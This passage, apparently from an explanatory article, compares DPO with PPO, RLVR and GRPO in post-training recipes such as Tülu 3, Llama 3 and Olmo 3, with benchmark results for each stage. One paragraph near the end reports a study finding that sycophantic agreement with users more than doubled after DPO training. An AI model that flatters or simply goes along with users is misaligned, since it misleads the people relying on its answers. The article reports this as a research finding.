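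A month later, Tülu 2 showed that DPO also worked at 70 billion parameters. Its announcement set off the debate of November 2023. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the report on the model, found that DPO training was stable.

Meta then chose DPO for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta preferred it to PPO because it needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. In each round of training, DPO mainly used recent comparisons between responses from the best models of earlier rounds, so the data stayed closer to the policy than a fixed public dataset would have. Meta also changed its DPO training to prevent likelihood displacement.

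Meta replaced PPO with DPO for Llama 3 but still used an explicit reward model for rejection sampling. It sampled several responses from a model and used the one the reward model scored highest for supervised fine-tuning.

### Tülu 3

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe a recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. For most of the DPO data, they sampled responses to each prompt from four models in a varied pool and had GPT-4o rate each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The response with the highest average rating became the preferred one, and a random lower-rated response became the rejected one. This gave about 271,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model.

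The report's introduction calls these data on-policy, but only 19,444 of the pairs in the final mix, about 7%, are labeled that way. Each of those pairs has one response from the fine-tuned model that DPO started from and one from a different model. No responses were sampled from the policy as it changed during training, so this was offline DPO. Even so, adding the on-policy pairs gave better average results than using only other models' responses.

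The researchers used a version of DPO that divides each response's log-ratio by its length, to reduce the bias towards long responses. They set $\beta$ to 5, but the division gives a 50-token response an effective weight of $5/50=0.1$ and a 100-token response 0.05, so at these lengths the setting is no stricter than the usual $\beta$ of 0.1.

In early tests on UltraFeedback, length-normalised DPO was the only method that improved on the starting model's average of 55.7. Ordinary DPO reached 55.2, and the better of two PPO runs reached 55.5. The settings mattered as much as the method. With the same learning rate and $\beta$, length-normalised DPO scored 57.3 after one pass through the data and 53.4 after three.

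Lambert and colleagues later compared DPO and PPO on the same prompts. PPO's average score was slightly lower, and it used about 14 times as much machine time (about 28 hours on two machines, compared with four hours on one for DPO). They had not tuned the reward model and thought PPO might improve with more work, but they chose DPO because it needed less compute. Some of the same researchers had found PPO slightly ahead in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, so their choice isn't evidence that DPO produces better models.

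DPO raised the average benchmark score from 60.6 to 64.7 for the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 72.6 to 76.2 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The reinforcement learning stage that followed raised the smaller model's average by 0.4 points and did not raise the larger model's. It mostly improved the skills it trained. For example, the smaller model's GSM8K score rose from 84.3 to 87.6.

### Why checkable tasks moved to reinforcement learning

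Lambert and colleagues named the last stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It keeps the RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a program. The program checks whether the policy's final answer matches the known one or whether its response follows the instruction. A correct response receives a reward of 10, and any other receives 0. The training set had about 30,000 prompts, half mathematics problems and half instructions with checkable constraints.

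A checker removes one of the main weaknesses of PPO-based RLHF. It is a program that compares final answers, so unlike a reward model, it stays reliable however far the policy moves. When the researchers added a reward model's scores to the checker's, results got worse, which they attributed to noise. Training with a checker can still cause over-optimisation, as runs that moved further from the starting model usually had lower averages across all benchmarks.

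When answers can be checked, reinforcement learning also needs less data preparation than DPO. A mathematics problem and its answer are enough, without a written solution or a pair of good and bad ones. DPO could use the same checker to sort sampled solutions into correct and incorrect ones. Xu and colleagues did this with programs, but PPO did better in their experiments.

Tülu 3 used PPO for this stage. Many later recipes use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dispenses with the value network. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. In the version used for Olmo 3, the institute's next major release after OLMo 2, the advantage of response $i$ in a group of $G$ is

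$$A_i=r(x,y_i)-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r(x,y_j)$$

Suppose the policy writes eight solutions, two of them correct, and each correct solution gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) discard such groups and sample more prompts to fill the batch.

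They also drop the KL penalty, because it restricts updates and they saw no over-optimisation or instability without it. For checkable tasks, this leaves only one of PPO's four networks, the policy, so the argument for using DPO to save memory is weaker. The last stage also no longer optimises the objective that DPO was derived from, since that objective includes the penalty.

Generating responses still takes a lot of computing power. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, it took about five times as much as the updates did, and the hardware running the updates spent 75% of its time waiting for responses.

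### Olmo 3

Between the two releases, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) applied the same three stages to the institute's own base models. DPO settings did not carry over well. The best learning rate for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was $2\times10^{-6}$, ten times the rate for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3.

Olmo 3 changed the source of the comparisons. For its reasoning models, called Think, the preferred response to every prompt came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth the size. No person or judge model compared the two. The method, called delta learning, is based on the assumption that the larger model's response is better and that the gap in quality matters more than the quality of either response. Neither response came from the model being trained, so the data were entirely off-policy.

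Ettinger and colleagues tested the idea on a development model with 7 billion parameters that averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. Further supervised fine-tuning on the Qwen3 32B responses lowered the average to 64.5. DPO on the same responses, paired with the small model's, raised it to 72.9. The developers suggest that the preferred responses were no longer good enough to imitate, but that their contrast with worse ones was still useful for training.

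For the Instruct models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, they added pairs ranked by GPT-4.1. Using newer models to write the responses brought no improvement at first, probably because all the responses were good. The average rose from 55.4 to 57.4 when they made sure to include responses from weak models and always used the worst response as the rejected one. Combining these pairs with the Qwen pairs gave an average of 60.4.

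Another experiment trained the 7-billion-parameter Think model with and without each of the last two stages:

| | No reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| With DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it, so most of its benefit remained after the last stage. In this table, reinforcement learning added 1.4 points after DPO and 1.8 directly after supervised fine-tuning, although Ettinger and colleagues write that it brings greater improvements after DPO. The final score is higher with DPO because reinforcement learning starts from a higher score. Each figure comes from a single run, and the difference between 1.4 and 1.8 is within the noise the developers measured in their benchmarks.

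The stages also improve different skills, and a later stage can undo gains from an earlier one. The next table compares three released models. The test settings differ between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so only the changes along each row are comparable.

| Model | Benchmark | Fine-tuned | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| | IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
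| | AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| | IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| | IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 93.8 |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |

In Tülu 3, DPO accounts for most of the improvement on all three benchmarks. In the Olmo models, reinforcement learning accounts for much more of the improvement on tasks with checkable answers. On AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, the Instruct model's score rose from 8.2 to 23.3 with DPO and then to 57.9 with reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests general chat, DPO raised scores substantially and reinforcement learning reversed some of the gains. The Think model's score ended exactly where it had been before DPO, after its developers extended the last stage by 21 days on 224 GPUs.

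### What DPO is still used for

The Olmo recipe uses DPO to improve general chat, to learn from data that no longer help as demonstrations, and to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. On AIME problems, the DPO model was more likely than the fine-tuned one to produce at least one correct solution in up to 32 attempts. This matters because reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model produces it.

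The developers also used DPO to control length, removing chat pairs whose responses differed by more than 100 tokens so that the Instruct model would learn to be brief. Its mathematics scores were lower after this version of DPO, but the smaller model ended up with better results after reinforcement learning, possibly because shorter answers made better use of the limit on response length. Chat scores peaked at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then stagnated or fell, so the developers tuned the size of the dataset too.

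Comparisons can also pass on unwanted habits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each training stage for sycophantic agreement, the tendency to go along with the user. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs led to a lower rate than training only on the Qwen pairs, so the source of the comparisons seems to matter.

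*Rufus-Air* (2026) uses GRPO with an explicit reward model from the Skywork series, instead of DPO, for qualities that a program can't check. Its developers wanted to reward the policy's own responses rather than those in a fixed dataset. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset, but didn't train on its responses or labels. This choice is easier than it was in 2023 because developers can now use good public reward models instead of collecting comparisons and training their own.

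### How much the reports can show

These recipes are a small and unusual sample. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data. Companies that sell access to their models disclose little about how they train them, so outsiders cannot tell how common DPO is among the strongest systems. The most detailed evidence comes from three similar recipes at one institute, and they are not independent findings because its teams share code, data and staff.

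The choices also reflect computing time and convenience. A DPO run is short, so developers can try dozens of datasets and settings in the time that one reinforcement learning run takes. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, a complete search over DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, while the first reinforcement learning run took about five days. A stage's contribution depends partly on how much effort went into it, and the stages differed in both data and computing power. The developers also used benchmark scores to pick which version of each model to keep, which can make gains look larger than they would on new tasks.

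### The labels

Developers have given the DPO stage several names:

| Report | Description of DPO |
|---|---|
| *Zephyr* | Distillation of alignment from a larger model |
| *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Tülu 2) | An RLHF algorithm |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Alignment with human preferences |
| Lambert and colleagues (Tülu 3) | Preference tuning; a direct alignment algorithm |
| Ettinger and colleagues (Olmo 3) | Preference tuning; contrastive learning |
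| *Rufus-Air* | An offline preference method |

None of these labels is "reinforcement learning". The Tülu 2 report comes closest, since it proposes comparing DPO with "other RLHF algorithms (e.g., PPO)". A year later, the same institute's Tülu 3 report distinguished reinforcement learning algorithms, such as PPO, from direct alignment algorithms, such as DPO. The former rely on a learned estimate of reward or value, while the latter skip that estimate and train on the preference data. But the report also explains that DPO trains an implicit reward model along with the policy, so this criterion doesn't separate the two groups cleanly.

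The vocabulary probably changed because Tülu 3 had two stages after supervised fine-tuning, and they needed different names. Tülu 2 had only one, in which DPO replaced the PPO used in InstructGPT, so "RLHF" was a natural name for that stage. Other writers have adopted Tülu 3's division. *WildTrace* (2026), which retrains Olmo 3 to study how to detect training data, lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO as three paradigms. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, calls DPO a cheaper descendant of RLHF but keeps "reinforcement learning" for the stage after it.

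In both Olmo 3 and Rufus-Air, the developers give the name "reinforcement learning" to the stage in which the policy writes new responses and receives a score for them. The name doesn't depend on whether a program can check the answers. In Olmo 3's last stage, a language model grades the policy's answers to open-ended chat prompts, and the developers call that reinforcement learning too.
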